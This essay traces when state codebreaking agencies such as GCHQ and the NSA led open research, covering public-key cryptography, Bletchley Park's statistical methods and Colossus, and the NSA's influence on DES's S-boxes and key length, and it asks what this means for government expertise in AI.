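# Cryptography and signals intelligence: where state expertise exceeded industry's, and whether it could in AI

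## Ciphers, codebreaking agencies and what a technical lead means

Cryptography is the study of methods for keeping information secret and for detecting forgery and tampering. Cryptanalysis is the study of ways to read encrypted messages, or to defeat other cryptographic protections, without the key. Governments have practiced both since the Renaissance, nearly always in secret, and for much of the twentieth century a few state agencies knew things about them that companies and universities did not. In *Cryptology Goes Public*, the historian David Kahn (1979) called the field largely a government monopoly. Outside the US National Security Agency (NSA), he wrote, there had long been only a few hundred hobbyists who solved pencil-and-paper puzzles.

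The agencies no longer have that monopoly. Cryptography now protects cash machines, web pages and private messages, and a large research community studies it openly. In 2026, AI companies reported cryptographic weaknesses to the NSA. The agencies' old advantage is now relevant to whether security agencies could give governments comparable expertise in advanced AI.

### Ciphers and keys

A cipher is a procedure for turning a readable message, the plaintext, into an unreadable one, the ciphertext, and back again. Its variable part is the key, which in a modern cipher is a string of bits (zeros and ones). Only the key has to stay secret. In the 1970s, the US National Bureau of Standards, now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), looked for a national cipher. According to *Data Encryption Standard*, NIST's history of that search, the security of any candidate had to depend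 on the key alone, because the bureau meant to publish everything else.

An attacker with no better method can try every key. Each bit of a key can be 0 or 1, so each added bit doubles the number of possible keys, and a key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values. The cipher that the bureau adopted, the Data Encryption Standard (DES), has a 56-bit key and therefore about 72 quadrillion possible keys. On average, the attacker finds the right one after trying half of them. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for about $130,000 that could try half the keys in roughly four and a half days. One more bit would have increased that time to nine days, and ten more bits would have increased it to over twelve years.

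The successor to DES, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), has keys of at least 128 bits. NIST's *Commerce Secretary Announces New Standard for Global Information Security* describes a hypothetical machine that could recover a DES key in one second. The same machine would need about 149 trillion years to recover a 128-bit AES key, which is 72 bits longer, because each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. Kahn had made the general point in 1979 that a codemaker can always stay ahead of a codebreaker who relies on computing power, since doubling the length of the key squares the number of trials.

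A codebreaking agency therefore wants an attack that is faster than trying every key. Finding one is a cryptanalytic discovery, and a cipher of this kind is good, by the usual definition, if no such attack exists. The discovery is useful only while the cipher's users are unaware of it, which is the main reason agencies guard their methods so closely.

DES and AES are block ciphers, which encrypt data in fixed-size blocks using a secret key. DES encrypts 64 bits at a time in 16 rounds. Each round combines substitution, in which tables replace small groups of bits with others, and permutation, which shuffles the order of the bits. AES uses 128-bit blocks.

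A hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, without using a key. The value serves as a fingerprint of the data, and nobody can feasibly work back from it to the original. Someone who downloads a file can compute its fingerprint and compare it with the one the publisher announced. If they match, the file has almost certainly arrived unaltered. The scheme fails if an attacker can make two different files with the same fingerprint, because one can then pass for the other.

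Before two people can use a cipher with a shared secret key, one has to get the key to the other. NIST's *Guideline for Using Crypto Standards* calculates that 1,000 people would need 499,500 keys for each pair to have its own, all delivered in secret beforehand. Public-key cryptography removes the need for that delivery. Each person has two mathematically related keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it, so a thousand pairs of keys are enough. In many such systems, the private key can also produce a digital signature that anyone can check with the public key.

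The best-known public-key method, RSA, is named after Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, who announced it in 1977. It relies on the fact that multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, while recovering them from their product appears to be very hard. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026) explains that public-key encryption depends on an unproven assumption that some operations are harder to undo than to do. In 1994, Peter Shor showed that a sufficiently capable quantum computer could factor large numbers efficiently. This prompted the search for post-quantum cryptography, public-key methods based on different mathematics that should withstand such machines.

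### The agencies and their two missions

Signals intelligence is intelligence gained by intercepting communications and, where they are encrypted, breaking the encryption. Britain set up a permanent peacetime agency for this work, the Government Code and Cypher School, on 1 November 1919, with about 50 staff. Its public task was to protect Britain's own codes and its private one was to study the ciphers of foreign powers, according to History Today's *Beyond Bletchley*. It became the Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ) in 1946, according to The National Archives' *Records created or inherited by Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ)*. In the United States, President Truman established the NSA by a memorandum of 24 October 1952, reproduced in NSA's *Truman Memorandum*.

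The NSA, like GCHQ, both breaks foreign codes and protects its own country's. NSA's *Mission & Combat Support* lists both foreign signals intelligence and cybersecurity. The agency's protective work includes setting rules for the systems that carry the government's most sensitive information. Under the timetable in NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), new commercial equipment for those systems must support quantum-resistant algorithms by 2027.

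An agency's codebreaking and protective missions draw on the same mathematics and often conflict. Suppose an agency's mathematician finds a flaw in a cipher that banks and foreign ministries both use. The codebreakers can use the flaw to read foreign traffic, but their colleagues on the protective side have a reason to warn the banks, and a warning would probably reach the ministries too. Kahn described such a dispute inside the NSA over DES, in which the codebreakers wanted a cipher weak enough for the agency to solve when foreigners used it and the codemakers wanted a sound one. He wrote only that the debate "seems" to have happened, and gave no source for it.

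The National Bureau of Standards was a civilian office in the Commerce Department that wrote technical standards. When it began its computer security work in 1972, businesses and universities had little expertise in encryption, and Ruth Davis, who ran the bureau's computer institute, asked the NSA to help evaluate any ciphers the bureau received. The U.S. Congress's *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1988) later made the bureau responsible for security standards for federal computer systems. According to a summary by the privacy group EPIC, also titled *Computer Security Act of 1987*, the law limited the NSA to technical assistance in the civilian field.

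An act of Congress could settle who had the legal authority, but not whose judgment people would trust on whether a cipher was sound. A body has this second kind of authority, technical standing, because others accept that it understands the technology at least as well as they do. The NSA had it in 1972 without any statute, because hardly anyone else could check the mathematics.

### How to date a lead

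A technical lead here means the time between when an agency discovers a technique and when someone outside government independently discovers or publishes it. Outsiders cannot observe a lead while it lasts, so historians have to reconstruct it afterwards from three kinds of evidence.

Declassified papers are the most precise evidence of a technical lead. *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, by the GCHQ cryptographer James Ellis, describes the agency's early work on public-key cryptography and lists its internal reports, with their dates, beside the open publications. GCHQ released it in 1997. Ellis's colleague Clifford Cocks described what is essentially RSA in a report of 20 November 1973, and the RSA inventors' first memo is dated 4 April 1977, so GCHQ's lead was about three years and four months. Schneier (1998), in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, reported that experts believed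 GCHQ's claims.

Even when the papers are available, the length of a lead can depend on which date is used. Malcolm Williamson, another of Ellis's colleagues, wrote up a method for agreeing on a key over an open line on 10 August 1976, three months before Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the same method. But Ellis added that Williamson had the idea much earlier than he wrote it down, and the length of a lead measured from that point depends on the memory of people who were there.

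Designers' later accounts of their own ciphers are not neutral evidence. Coppersmith (1994) revealed in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that the IBM team behind DES had known by 1974 about differential cryptanalysis, a powerful attack that outsiders published only around 1990. Coppersmith had helped design the cipher and wrote partly to dispel suspicions about it. But his account can be tested, because the cipher has been public since 1975 and anyone can examine whether its tables resist the attack.

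An agency's lead ends when outside researchers rediscover its technique and publish it. Open research also shows where the agencies had no lead. Ellis conceded that nobody inside his closed community had anticipated the "knapsack" schemes, a family of public-key methods that Ralph Merkle and Hellman introduced in 1977 and that later proved weak. An agency that discovers a technique first may also not be the first to use it. Schneier pointed out that the first military device to use public-key cryptography, the STU-III secure telephone, came only in the 1980s, long after academics had developed the subject.

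### What the evidence leaves out

Outsiders cannot tell how many secrets agencies still keep. Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition* records that after Coppersmith's disclosure, Adi Shamir, one of the outsiders who had rediscovered the attack, challenged him to say that he had found no stronger attack on DES since. Coppersmith chose not to answer. His silence is consistent with either a further lead of many years or no lead at all. The NSA's history with public-key cryptography is also uncertain. In 1979 Kahn relayed a report that the agency's experts had invented a form of it some years earlier, and in 1998 Schneier still could not say whether that was true.

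The Second World War offers the best warning against judging a state's cryptanalytic skill from the open record. British officials made an organized effort to keep Ultra, the country's reading of German ciphers, out of published histories, and it stayed out until the early 1970s. Aldrich (2004), in *Policing the Past*, found that in July 1945 Britain's senior intelligence committee told the military chiefs that the source must never be disclosed. The government told its official historians about Ultra but required them to conceal it, and it screened the memoirs of generals and ministers. A scholar relying on the open record in 1965 would have missed the state's largest cryptanalytic success. The historian Herbert Butterfield gave a similar warning at the time, that governments hand over the keys to every drawer but one and encourage the belief that the last drawer holds nothing important.

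Agencies also choose what to release and when. According to Ellis, officials normally approve disclosure only once further secrecy would plainly bring no benefit. The timing can also serve a purpose. When GCHQ's director, Robert Hannigan, gave a speech at MIT on the disputed subject of backdoors (deliberate hidden weaknesses in encryption), he published two of Ellis's 1970 papers alongside it. The Aperiodical, a mathematics site, suggested that he may have wanted to reaffirm the agency's credentials. Released records can also be withdrawn. The American Historical Association (2002) reported that the US National Archives had withdrawn thousands of pages on intelligence that historians had already used, including translated radio intercepts. *Declassification and the “Crisis” in Intelligence History* (Aftergood, 2010) reported that the historian Stephen Budiansky had told the NSA that outside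 scholars might give up on the subject.

These gaps bias the record in both directions. Hidden successes make the state look less capable than it was, while an agency that reveals its successes but not its failures looks more capable. A lead enters the record only after it has ended or someone has decided to reveal it, so the longest leads are the most likely to be missing, and recent decades will show fewer leads than the 1970s even if the agencies haven't changed. The known cases can therefore establish that leads of several years existed, and often how they arose, but they are a poor basis for estimating an average lead or concluding that the state has fallen behind.

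### Why the question matters for AI

A government that understands a technology less well than the firms it oversees must rely on their account of it. Suppose a regulator asks whether a new AI model could help an attacker break into a power grid, and the company chooses the tests, runs them and interprets the results. The regulator can ask for more documents and may have every legal power it needs, but without its own experts it may not know which test is missing or whether a reassuring score means anything.

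The standards bureau was in roughly this position in the early 1970s, except that the body that knew more was another government agency. The bureau had the authority to approve a cipher but depended on the NSA to judge whether it was any good. Even Dennis Branstad, whom the bureau hired in 1973 to lead the work, had come from the NSA. When critics suspected that the NSA had planted a hidden weakness in DES, its assurances could not settle the matter because the reasons behind the design were secret.

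State expertise does not automatically become public knowledge. AI Frontiers raises the possibility that an AI company might discover a general break of public-key encryption and that the government might then swear the company to secrecy. This is speculation, but the agencies already keep some of their own expertise secret.

The first question, therefore, is what produced the state's lead. Possible causes include the NSA's mathematicians, its computers (which Kahn thought were among the biggest and fastest anywhere), a supply of real intercepted traffic to work on, and the fact that nobody outside was trying. A government could buy only some of these again for AI. The second question is how much harm the lead did through weaknesses left unrepaired, research suppressed or repeated, and trust lost when the facts came out. In 1979 Kahn was already wondering whether the NSA's closed system could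 stay a step ahead of an open community of scientists, or whether the outsiders would catch up and pass it.

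## Wartime codebreaking and the statistics and machines it produced

Second World War codebreaking is an early case in which historians can check the state's lead against dated papers. Most of those papers come from Bletchley Park, the country house about 50 miles from London where the Government Code and Cypher School read German and Japanese traffic. Whitfield Diffie writes in his introduction to Good, Michie and Timms's *Breaking Teleprinter Ciphers at Bletchley Park* (2015) that agencies recruited mainly linguists in the First World War but wanted mathematicians by the end of the Second. Poland made this change earlier, hiring three young mathematicians in 1932 to attack Enigma, the main German cipher machine, according to Zabell (2023) in *The Secret Life of I. J. Good*. They read about three-quarters of its messages for much of the decade, and Poland gave their methods to Britain and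 France in July 1939.

### Scoring evidence in decibans

Enigma passed each letter through a plugboard and three wheels that turned between letters. The German navy chose its three wheels from eight, which allowed 336 orders. The Bombe, an electromechanical machine for testing Enigma settings, took about 20 minutes to test each order, so one Bombe would have taken 112 hours to test them all. Alan Turing, who ran the naval section, Hut 8, devised a pencil-and-paper method called Banburismus that could, on a good day, identify the right-hand wheel, leaving 42 orders that one Bombe could test in 14 hours.

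The method began with two messages that had started with the left and middle wheels in the same positions. Staff slid one message along the other, up to 25 places either way. At one of those 50 alignments, the machine had enciphered both letters in each overlapping pair the same way, so a pair of identical German letters became a pair of identical ciphertext letters. Some letters are much more common than others in any language, so matches are more frequent at the right alignment than at a wrong one. Simpson (2010), in *Bayes at Bletchley Park*, gives Hut 8's figure for naval messages as 1 match in 17 pairs, against 1 in 26 for random letters, and Zabell gives the same rates. Turing called the frequency of matches the repeat rate. Jack Good, Turing's main statistical assistant in 1941, defines it in *A. M. Turing's statistical work in World War II* (1979) as the sum of the squares of the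 letter frequencies.

A match is 26/17, or 1.53, times as likely if the alignment is right as if it is wrong. For a pair that doesn't match, the ratio is (16/17) ÷ (25/26), or 0.979. Multiplying the ratios for all the pairs gives the factor by which the evidence changes the odds on the alignment. Turing replaced the multiplication with addition by taking logarithms. His unit, the ban, stood for a factor of ten, and a deciban was a tenth of a ban:

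score in decibans = 10 × log₁₀ [ P(evidence if right) ÷ P(evidence if wrong) ]

The deciban was named after Banbury, the town where the sheets for the work were printed. A match adds about 1.85 decibans and a non-match subtracts about 0.09.

If two messages overlap by 100 letters and 9 of the pairs match, the matches add 16.6 decibans and the 91 non-matches subtract 8.5. The net gain of about 8 decibans multiplies the odds that the alignment is correct by about 6.5. With 50 equally likely alignments, those odds started at 1 to 49 and are now about 1 to 7.5, so the alignment is still probably wrong.

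Nine matches is also lucky, since the right alignment produces about six per 100 letters on average. Six matches are worth only about 2 decibans, and it takes 17 decibans to bring odds of 1 to 49 up to even. Single letters alone would therefore need an overlap of about 800 letters, but naval Enigma messages had no more than about 200. Turing addressed this by giving extra weight to longer repeats, which occur when the same word falls at the same place in both messages. In *Paper on Statistics of Repetitions* (2015), a wartime report not typeset until that year, he asks how much to trust an overlap of 105 letters with one four-letter repeat, two two-letter repeats and fifteen single ones. He starts by comparing passages of unenciphered text and picking out the cases with exactly the same pattern of repeats, which required a large stock of German naval text.

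Hut 8 made the procedure simple enough for staff without mathematical training. The staff punched each message into a long sheet, laid one sheet over another above a light and counted the holes where light came through. Good suggested scoring in whole half-decibans, which made most scores single digits, and calculated that the rounding lost little information. In Banks (1996), *A Conversation with I. J. Good*, he estimated that the change had halved the work. Once staff knew the true alignments, they could work out where the right-hand wheel had pushed its neighbor forward. Each of the first five wheels did this at a different letter, presumably because the designers thought it would make the machine more secure, and the letter therefore identified the wheel.

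Much of this mathematics was already public. Good acknowledged that Harold Jeffreys had published the theorem behind the odds calculation in 1939, that the philosopher Charles Peirce had used the logarithm in 1878, and that the American cryptanalyst William Friedman had described the repeat rate under another name in 1922. Turing's main addition was to keep adding scores until the total was high enough to accept an alignment or low enough to reject it. Statisticians now call this sequential analysis and usually credit Abraham Wald, who developed it independently for wartime use. Wald published it in 1945, four or five years after Turing's work.

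The codebreakers' lead was much shorter when measured to independent discovery. Good recalled describing the method to the statistician George Barnard in London, without mentioning codes, and learning that Barnard was already using nearly the same one to choose between batches of manufactured goods. Zabell dates the conversation to 1941 or 1942, and Turing's statistical ideas date from 1940 or 1941, so the lead over Barnard was two years at most. Barnard was also working for the government, at the Ministry of Supply. During the war, several statisticians, codebreakers among them, had to make decisions quickly from as little data as possible.

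### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

A second statistical method stayed inside the agency for longer. German naval operators chose three-letter groups, or trigrams, from a book and disguised them with one of nine tables. They favored some trigrams, often those near the tops of pages, so Hut 8 could look for the table that turned the day's traffic back into popular trigrams. To score the tables, it needed a probability for each of the 17,576 possible trigrams, most of which had appeared rarely or never.

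The obvious estimate for a trigram that has appeared *r* times in a sample of *N* is *r*/*N*. It gives zero to everything not yet seen, and too much to trigrams that happened to turn up once. Turing instead used the number of different trigrams that had appeared exactly *r* times, written *nᵣ*, and estimated the probability as

((*r* + 1) ÷ *N*) × (*nᵣ₊₁* ÷ *nᵣ*)

In a sample of 1,000 trigrams where 400 different trigrams appear once and 100 appear twice, the estimated probability of a trigram seen once is (2 ÷ 1,000) × (100 ÷ 400), or 0.0005, half its observed frequency. By the same reasoning, the estimated chance that the next trigram will be new is *n₁*/*N*, the number of trigrams seen once divided by the sample size, which is 40 percent here.

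With Turing's permission, Good published the formula in *Biometrika* in 1953 as a method for estimating the frequencies of animal species and words. Statisticians now call it the Good-Turing estimate. Good worked at GCHQ by then, and the journal, contrary to its usual practice, left out his affiliation. The codebreakers' lead of about twelve years ended because an insider published the formula, not because an outsider rediscovered it. Good did not reveal until 2000 what Hut 8 had used it for.

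### What Colossus counted

The German high command sent its most important messages to the armies by teleprinter, through a cipher machine that the British called Tunny. A teleprinter represents each character as five bits. Tunny added two more streams of five bits to the message, one from five "chi" wheels that stepped after every character and one from five "psi" wheels that sometimes stood still. Equal bits add to 0 and unequal bits add to 1, so adding the same stream a second time removes it. A German operator once made the mistake of sending two long, nearly identical messages at the same setting. The mathematician Bill Tutte and his colleagues used them to deduce the machine's entire structure without having seen one.

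Tunny's weakness was that its psi wheels either all moved or all stood still. When they stood still, they added the same five bits to two successive characters, so adding those characters together canceled the psi contribution. Tutte's test applied this to the first two bits of each character. If the codebreaker also removed the chi stream at its correct setting, the result contained noticeably more of one bit than the other. At a wrong setting, the two bits were about equally common. The first two chi wheels had 41 and 31 positions, so the codebreaker had to find which of 1,271 combinations gave the uneven count.

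Colossus read the message from paper tape at 5,000 characters a second, according to Codes and Ciphers' *The Colossus*. On each pass of the tape, its circuits generated the chi patterns for one trial setting, combined them with the message and counted the result. For a message of 5,000 characters, testing all 1,271 settings of two chi wheels would take about 21 minutes, while testing the more than 22 million settings of all five would take about 255 days. Tutte's discovery that two wheels could be tackled alone was therefore as necessary as the electronics. After Colossus had found the chi settings, another section removed the psi layer, mostly through knowledge of German.

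Tommy Flowers, a telephone engineer at the Post Office's research station, designed and built Colossus, at first on his own initiative. According to Randell's *The COLOSSUS*, it had 1,500 valves, the vacuum tubes used as electronic switches before transistors. Most engineers thought a machine with so many valves could not work, and Good doubted it too, but Flowers knew that valves rarely fail if left switched on. Colossus did its first operational work on 5 February 1944, according to Simpson. The US Army and the University of Pennsylvania showed their electronic calculating machine, ENIAC, to the public two years later, in February 1946.

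Whether this put Britain two years ahead in computers depends on whether Colossus counts as one. Zabell mentions the argument that it was the first programmable computer, because users could rewire it for other tasks. Haigh and Priestley (2018), in *Colossus and Programmability*, reexamined the original documents and concluded, to their own surprise, that it was neither programmable nor a computer. The only mathematical operation it carried out was counting, and its users could not fundamentally change the sequence of steps built into it. Their account is more careful, and it fits Flowers's 1977 remark that those involved had thought of it as "just another processor". Britain did lead in large-scale digital electronics, but Colossus could not do general arithmetic as ENIAC could.

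### Secrecy that outlasted the lead

ENIAC's announcement made the front page of the *New York Times*, but the British government said nothing about Colossus for three decades. When the computer scientist Brian Randell asked for information in the early 1970s, Prime Minister Edward Heath refused on the grounds that the operation still had current implications, according to the BBC's *The road to uncovering a wartime Colossus*. That may have been true, because at least one Colossus was still in use in the 1960s, according to a GCHQ release that Carpenter (2024) cited in a post to a mailing list for historians of computing.

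The government released photographs of Colossus in October 1975, and Randell described the machine to a conference at Los Alamos in June 1976. Officials had told him to present it as a computer and avoid discussing its purpose. Williams (2018), in *The First Public Discussion of the Secret Colossus Project*, recounts that one of its engineers, Allen Coombs, answered questions there for several hours while Randell leaned over to remind him of the Official Secrets Act. A BBC television series identified Colossus as a codebreaking machine in 1977, according to Computer Weekly's *One man's mission to uncover a WWII decryption machine*. The 500-page technical report that Good and two colleagues wrote in 1945 came out only after 2000. Even then, the US Department of Defense reviewed some of the notes and essays added by the report's modern editors.

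The statistical work stayed secret even longer. The National Archives' *Paper on Statistics of Repetitions by Alan Turing* explains that GCHQ withheld Turing's report on repetitions and a companion report because of "continuing sensitivity", then released both in 2012, the centenary of his birth. The companion, *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography* (2015), was an introduction for newcomers that applied the scoring of evidence to four classical ciphers. By 2012 statisticians had been using such methods openly for more than half a century. Good listed the methods' properties in an article he wrote for the NSA's internal journal in 1965. The NSA did not release the article until 2011, after an appeal under the Freedom of Information Act, although it was marked "Unclassified" and its results seem to have been public for over thirty years.

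The effects of the secrecy are harder to judge. Haigh and Priestley's evidence casts doubt on the philosopher Jack Copeland's argument that the internet and the personal computer might have arrived a decade or more earlier if Britain had kept the Colossus machines and built a research center around them. Flowers wanted to build electronic telephone exchanges and had little interest in computing. The effect on Flowers and his colleagues is clearer, since they received no public credit for their work during the decades when lawyers and historians were deciding who had built the first computers.

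### Computers and statistics after the war

In the United States, codebreakers were among the computer industry's first customers. Engineering Research Associates, a Minnesota company that grew out of the Navy's wartime codebreaking group, delivered the Atlas computer to the Navy's codebreakers in 1950 and later sold a version commercially. IBM built Harvest for the NSA, which used it from 1962 to 1976. Harvest was an extension of Stretch, a supercomputer IBM had developed for the nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, and it processed long streams of characters at high speed, as Colossus had. Some wartime codebreakers also went on to work at the NSA. Howard Campaigne, an American who had worked at Bletchley Park, became its chief of research, according to a note published with Flowers's *Design of Colossus* (1983).

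Through these purchases, the agency got machines that few others could afford, while the companies earned money and gained practice. Most of the engineering knowledge came from the companies. The agency knew what it wanted to count but could not fully explain this to the engineers.

Some of the mathematics was published openly. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit, ran a research center in Princeton for the NSA, where Leonard Baum and Lloyd Welch worked on what are now called hidden Markov models. Such a model describes something that moves between hidden states with fixed probabilities and produces a visible symbol at each step. A cipher machine is a natural example, since its wheels turn unseen and only the ciphertext is visible.

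The Baum-Welch method estimates the probabilities from the visible symbols alone. It starts with a guess and calculates how likely each hidden state was at each step, given the whole sequence. It then treats those likelihoods as if they were observed counts, computes new probabilities from them and repeats. Baum and Ted Petrie published the groundwork in the *Annals of Mathematical Statistics* in 1966. In 1970 Baum, Petrie and two colleagues proved in the same journal that no round makes the model fit the data worse. Researchers at IBM and Carnegie Mellon University used these models for speech recognition in the 1970s, with spoken sounds as the hidden states. The published papers don't show when the center first had the method, so they can't establish that it had a lead. They show that agency-funded mathematicians could publish a generally useful technique without describing its use against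 ciphers.

### What the agencies had that firms lacked

Private companies built much of the hardware even during the war. The British Tabulating Machine Company made Britain's Bombes, National Cash Register made the US Navy's, and Bletchley Park relied on commercial punched-card equipment. A government department built Colossus, but that department's expertise was in telephones. Good statisticians also worked outside the agencies, including Wald and Barnard.

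However, no company had the German traffic. Hut 8 took its figure of 1 in 17 from German naval messages and its trigram counts from the habits of German operators. Even the agency sometimes ran short of material and had to rely on captured material. In March 1941 the Royal Navy took key lists from the German trawler *Krebs*. Hut 8 used them to reconstruct the tables that disguised the trigrams, and within months it was reading naval messages regularly.

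The codebreakers also had a single customer, the government, which needed results at once and could pay for them. When Turing, Hugh Alexander (later Good's chief) and two colleagues bypassed their director and wrote to Winston Churchill about shortages, they got almost everything they asked for. Colossus occupied half the staff of the Post Office research station, most of whom never learned what it was for. No company would have committed that much to a machine that only counted bits in German messages. The same resources eventually made Turing's method, Banburismus, unnecessary. Hut 8 stopped using it in September 1943, because Britain and the United States had built enough fast Bombes to test the wheel orders directly.

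## The Data Encryption Standard and the attack kept secret for sixteen years

Until about 1970 hardly anyone except governments needed a strong cipher. Then banks began to install cash machines. A thief who tapped the line between a cash machine and the bank's computer could record the message that approved a withdrawal and replay it until the machine was empty. In 1971 Lloyds Bank of London asked IBM about protecting its machines, according to Johnson's internal NSA history, *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989* (1998). IBM already had a cipher called Lucifer, which its researcher Horst Feistel had designed before there was a market for one. Konheim, a mathematician on the IBM team, writes that the company built Feistel's invention into the Lloyds machines. A group under Walter Tuchman then reworked Lucifer into the cipher that became DES.

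The National Bureau of Standards was looking for a cipher at the same time. Its first public call, in May 1973, brought in nothing that met its criteria, and the NSA began designing its own. Then Howard Rosenblum, the agency's deputy director for research and engineering, found out what Tuchman was doing. The agency gave Tuchman a security clearance and worked with him on IBM's cipher. IBM submitted it after the bureau's second call, in August 1974. The bureau published the specification in March 1975 and adopted it as a federal standard in 1977.

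Kahn supposed in 1979 that the NSA's codebreakers and codemakers had argued over DES, and Johnson confirms it. The agency blanked out the codebreakers' side when it released Johnson's chapter in 2007, but included it in a fuller text released later. The codebreakers feared that a good public cipher would spread to foreign governments, drug traffickers and terrorists. But the agency had recently discovered that the Soviet Union was collecting information on a large scale from the telephone calls of the US government and defense companies, which was a reason to give Americans a sound cipher. The codemakers won, and the agency then looked for ways to limit the damage to its codebreaking. It hoped that a single dominant standard would drive out rival ciphers, leaving fewer to worry about. It also wanted the standard to withstand every attack except a massive and expensive search through the keys.

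### Rounds and S-boxes

DES splits each 64-bit block into two halves of 32 bits. In each round, it puts one half and part of the key through a scrambling function and adds the result to the other half. The addition is the one that the Tunny machine used (equal bits give 0, unequal bits 1). Cryptographers call it XOR and write it ⊕. If *mᵢ* is the half that goes through the function in round *i*, and *kᵢ* is the selection of 48 key bits for that round, the next half is

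*mᵢ₊₁* = *mᵢ₋₁* ⊕ *f*(*kᵢ*, *mᵢ*)

XORing the same value twice cancels it, so anyone with the key can recompute *f* and undo the rounds one at a time. Decryption works for any function *f*, even a weak one, so the cipher's strength depends on which function the designers chose.

In DES, the function consists mainly of eight tables called S-boxes (substitution boxes), each of which takes six bits and returns four. The cipher first expands the 32 bits of the half to 48 by having neighboring boxes share bits. Each box shares its two left-hand bits with one neighbor and its two right-hand bits with the other, so only the two middle bits are its own. The cipher then XORs these 48 bits with the 48 key bits, looks up the results in the tables and shuffles the 32 output bits so that each box's output reaches several boxes in the next round.

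The S-boxes are the only part of DES that is not linear. Everything else is XOR and shuffling, and an attacker could break a cipher made only of those by solving a set of linear equations. Coppersmith recalls that an S-box with six input bits and four output bits was the largest that let the team fit the whole cipher on one chip in 1974. There are 2²⁵⁶ possible S-boxes of that size, which Loebenberger and Nüsken compare to the number of atomic particles in the observable universe, and IBM did not explain why it chose the eight it used.

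### What the NSA changed

Critics soon noticed that the tables were not random. In 1976 Martin Hellman and six colleagues worked out several of the design rules by reverse engineering. At a workshop that September, a group of mathematicians listed the key length and the "non-random structure of the S-boxes" among the cipher's potential weaknesses, according to a report by the standards bureau, then called NBS. Some critics suspected that the NSA had built in a backdoor, which they called a trapdoor.

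The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence began an inquiry in late 1977, which also covered complaints that the agency was pressuring academic cryptographers. Its staff interviewed people at the NSA, IBM and the bureau and read over 200 pages of documents. The study is classified, but the committee published a four-page *Unclassified Summary* (1978). Several insiders have also described the NSA's part. *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition* quotes Tuchman and Konheim. Dickie George of the NSA spoke about it at a security conference in 2011, and Route Fifty's *NSA reveals its secret* (2011) and GCN (2011) reported the talk.

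| Account | S-boxes | Key length |
|---|---|---|
| Senate Select Committee on Intelligence | The NSA "indirectly assisted" and did not tamper with the design | The NSA convinced IBM that a shorter key was sufficient |
| IBM's designers | Tuchman: the NSA "did not dictate a single wire". Konheim: the boxes went to Washington and "came back and were all different" | IBM agreed that the final length was more than adequate for commercial use, according to the committee |
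| Johnson, fuller release | The NSA worked with IBM to strengthen them | The NSA asked for 48 bits instead of 64, and the two sides settled on 56 |
| Dickie George, NSA | "We had to change the S-boxes" | The evaluators did not expect DES to last so long, so they made no provision for a longer key |

Most of the statements about the S-boxes can be reconciled. According to NIST, Tuchman told one of the bureau's workshops that he had changed the boxes to meet a security requirement he had not previously known. He later described the next step to a colleague, whose account appears in *IBM's original S-Boxes for DES?* (Hughes, 2004). A program ran over a weekend on an IBM 360/195 mainframe and printed sets of boxes that met the requirements, and the chip designers then chose the set that took up the least space. If the NSA supplied a requirement and IBM computed the tables, Tuchman's statement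 that the agency dictated no wiring and George's that it needed the boxes changed could both be true. *DES S-box Generator*, by De Meyer and Vaudenay, makes the story more plausible. Their program produces a full set of boxes under even stricter rules in about a minute, and they conclude that 1970s computers could have generated the originals.

Konheim's remark doesn't fit, since he describes the tables themselves coming back from Washington changed. The quotation is secondhand, but he was on the team. George said that even the NSA teams' own notes did not all agree.

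The conflict over the key is more serious. The committee reported that the NSA had persuaded IBM to accept a shorter key, but omitted the agency's request for 48 bits and its reason for wanting a short key. In 1992 a reporter at the *Houston Chronicle* asked the NSA whether it had ever tried to impose a weakness on DES. Citing the committee, the agency replied in writing that it "did not impose or attempt to impose any weakness" (Abernathy 1992, *The NSA Papers*). That is hard to reconcile with Johnson's account, in which the agency wanted a cipher weak enough to attack at great expense and asked for a shorter key than it got. The reply is defensible only if a publicly known short key doesn't count as a weakness.

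Johnson's book carries a notice that its conclusions are his and not necessarily the agency's. But he worked from the NSA's files and wrote for readers with security clearances, so he had little reason to invent an embarrassing request. eWeek's *We Owe Much to DES* gives the common short version, that the NSA itself changed the tables and shortened the key. In Johnson's account, the NSA had to bargain with IBM over the key's length and got half the reduction it wanted.

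### How differential cryptanalysis works

A codebreaker who has a plaintext but not the key can't follow it through DES, because unknown key bits enter at every S-box. Differential cryptanalysis avoids the problem by following two plaintexts at once and keeping track only of their difference, meaning the XOR of the two. Suppose that the message bits on their way to an S-box are *a* for the first plaintext and *b* for the second. The cipher adds the same key bits *k* to both, and the key cancels:

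(*a* ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*b* ⊕ *k*) = *a* ⊕ *b*

For example, let *a* be 101100, *b* be 011000 and *k* be 010011. The box receives 111111 and 001011, which differ by 110100, as *a* and *b* do. Any other key would change the two inputs but leave their difference the same. The attacker therefore knows the difference entering the box without knowing the key.

The attacker can then use the table to make a good guess at the output difference. The 64 possible inputs form 32 pairs that differ by 110100. If the table spread the output differences evenly, each of the 16 possible differences would come from two of these pairs. In the first S-box of DES, Coppersmith's example, only eight output differences occur, and one of them, 0010, comes from 8 of the 32 pairs, so an attacker who guesses 0010 is right a quarter of the time.

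The output difference passes into later rounds, where the attacker has to bet again. A complete series of bets predicts the difference at every round, and the probability that they all succeed is roughly the product of their separate probabilities. If two bets each succeed a quarter of the time, both succeed about one time in 16. A box that receives two equal inputs always gives two equal outputs, so only the boxes whose inputs differ, called active boxes, reduce the probability. The attacker therefore wants a series with as few active boxes as possible.

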